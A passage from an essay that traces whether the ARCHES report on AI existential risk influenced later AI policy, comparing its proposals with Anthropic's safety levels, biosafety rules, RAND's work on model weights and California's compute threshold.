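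Jason Matheny connects the two reports, but as an influence on ARCHES. Critch and Krueger open ARCHES with a long quotation from his 2007 article on reducing the risk of human extinction. Matheny later became RAND's president and co-wrote the 2023 interim version of its report on weights. Since he had written about extinction risk well before ARCHES, he probably did not need it to persuade him that new technologies can threaten humanity.

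### Biosafety as a shared source

Critch and Krueger compared AI oversight with American rules for research on recombinant DNA, and Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories. This similarity is weak evidence of a link, because American biosafety rules are well known and anybody looking for a way to manage dangerous research is likely to think of them. If the two drew on biology independently, they would likely have chosen different parts of it and kept the features of those parts.

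Anthropic's safety levels resemble biosafety levels more than they resemble the four classes of computing activity in ARCHES. Biosafety levels match the danger of a microbe to the precautions a laboratory must take, such as airlocks and protective suits, and Anthropic's levels match the danger of a model to the precautions its developer must take. The ARCHES classes depend on who must check the work, much as the NIH guidelines that ARCHES cites sort experiments mainly by whose approval they need. If Anthropic had been adapting ARCHES, it would probably have said more in its levels about outside regulators, whom the 2023 policy largely left out.

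Anderljung and colleagues cite six sources on the Federal Select Agent Program, under which American laboratories that hold certain dangerous microbes and toxins must register with the government and accept inspections. This program is a better model for Direction 26 than any that Critch and Krueger chose, because it combines registration with inspection and applies to anyone who possesses the material, whatever they plan to do with it. Critch and Krueger do not cite it in Direction 26, so people working from their list of analogies would have had to find it themselves.

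Because ARCHES and the later work share a source in biology, their resemblance alone is hardly evidence of influence. Somebody could still have read ARCHES and then looked up the biology.

### If nobody had written ARCHES

The compute thresholds and security levels would very probably be the same if Critch and Krueger had never written ARCHES. Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws in January 2020, five months before ARCHES. OpenAI would still have trained GPT-4, and it would still have been the obvious model to set a threshold near. Every work that Anderljung and colleagues cite would still have been available to them. LLaMA would still have leaked, and RAND would have interviewed the same experts.

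Without ARCHES, the differences would mostly concern people who study extinction risk. Yampolskiy would have cited one fewer work, Critch might not have written his 2020 article, and some students might have chosen other subjects. ARCHES may also have helped make extinction an acceptable subject for technical researchers. That could have mattered in 2023, when hundreds of them signed a public statement, suggested by Krueger, that compared the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. But Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Russell had been arguing about extinction for years, and the success of ChatGPT had made the subject urgent for people who had read none of them.

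The laws also lack the features that would most strongly suggest ARCHES influenced them. A drafter working from Direction 26 would probably have based the threshold on the computing power a whole company controls and set it well below the point of danger, expecting some developers to stop just short of it. California's drafters counted the computing power used for each model and set the threshold above almost every model that existed in 2023. A company with enormous computing power can therefore stay outside the law as long as each of its models takes less than 10^26 FLOP. Critch and Krueger's wording would have covered such a company.
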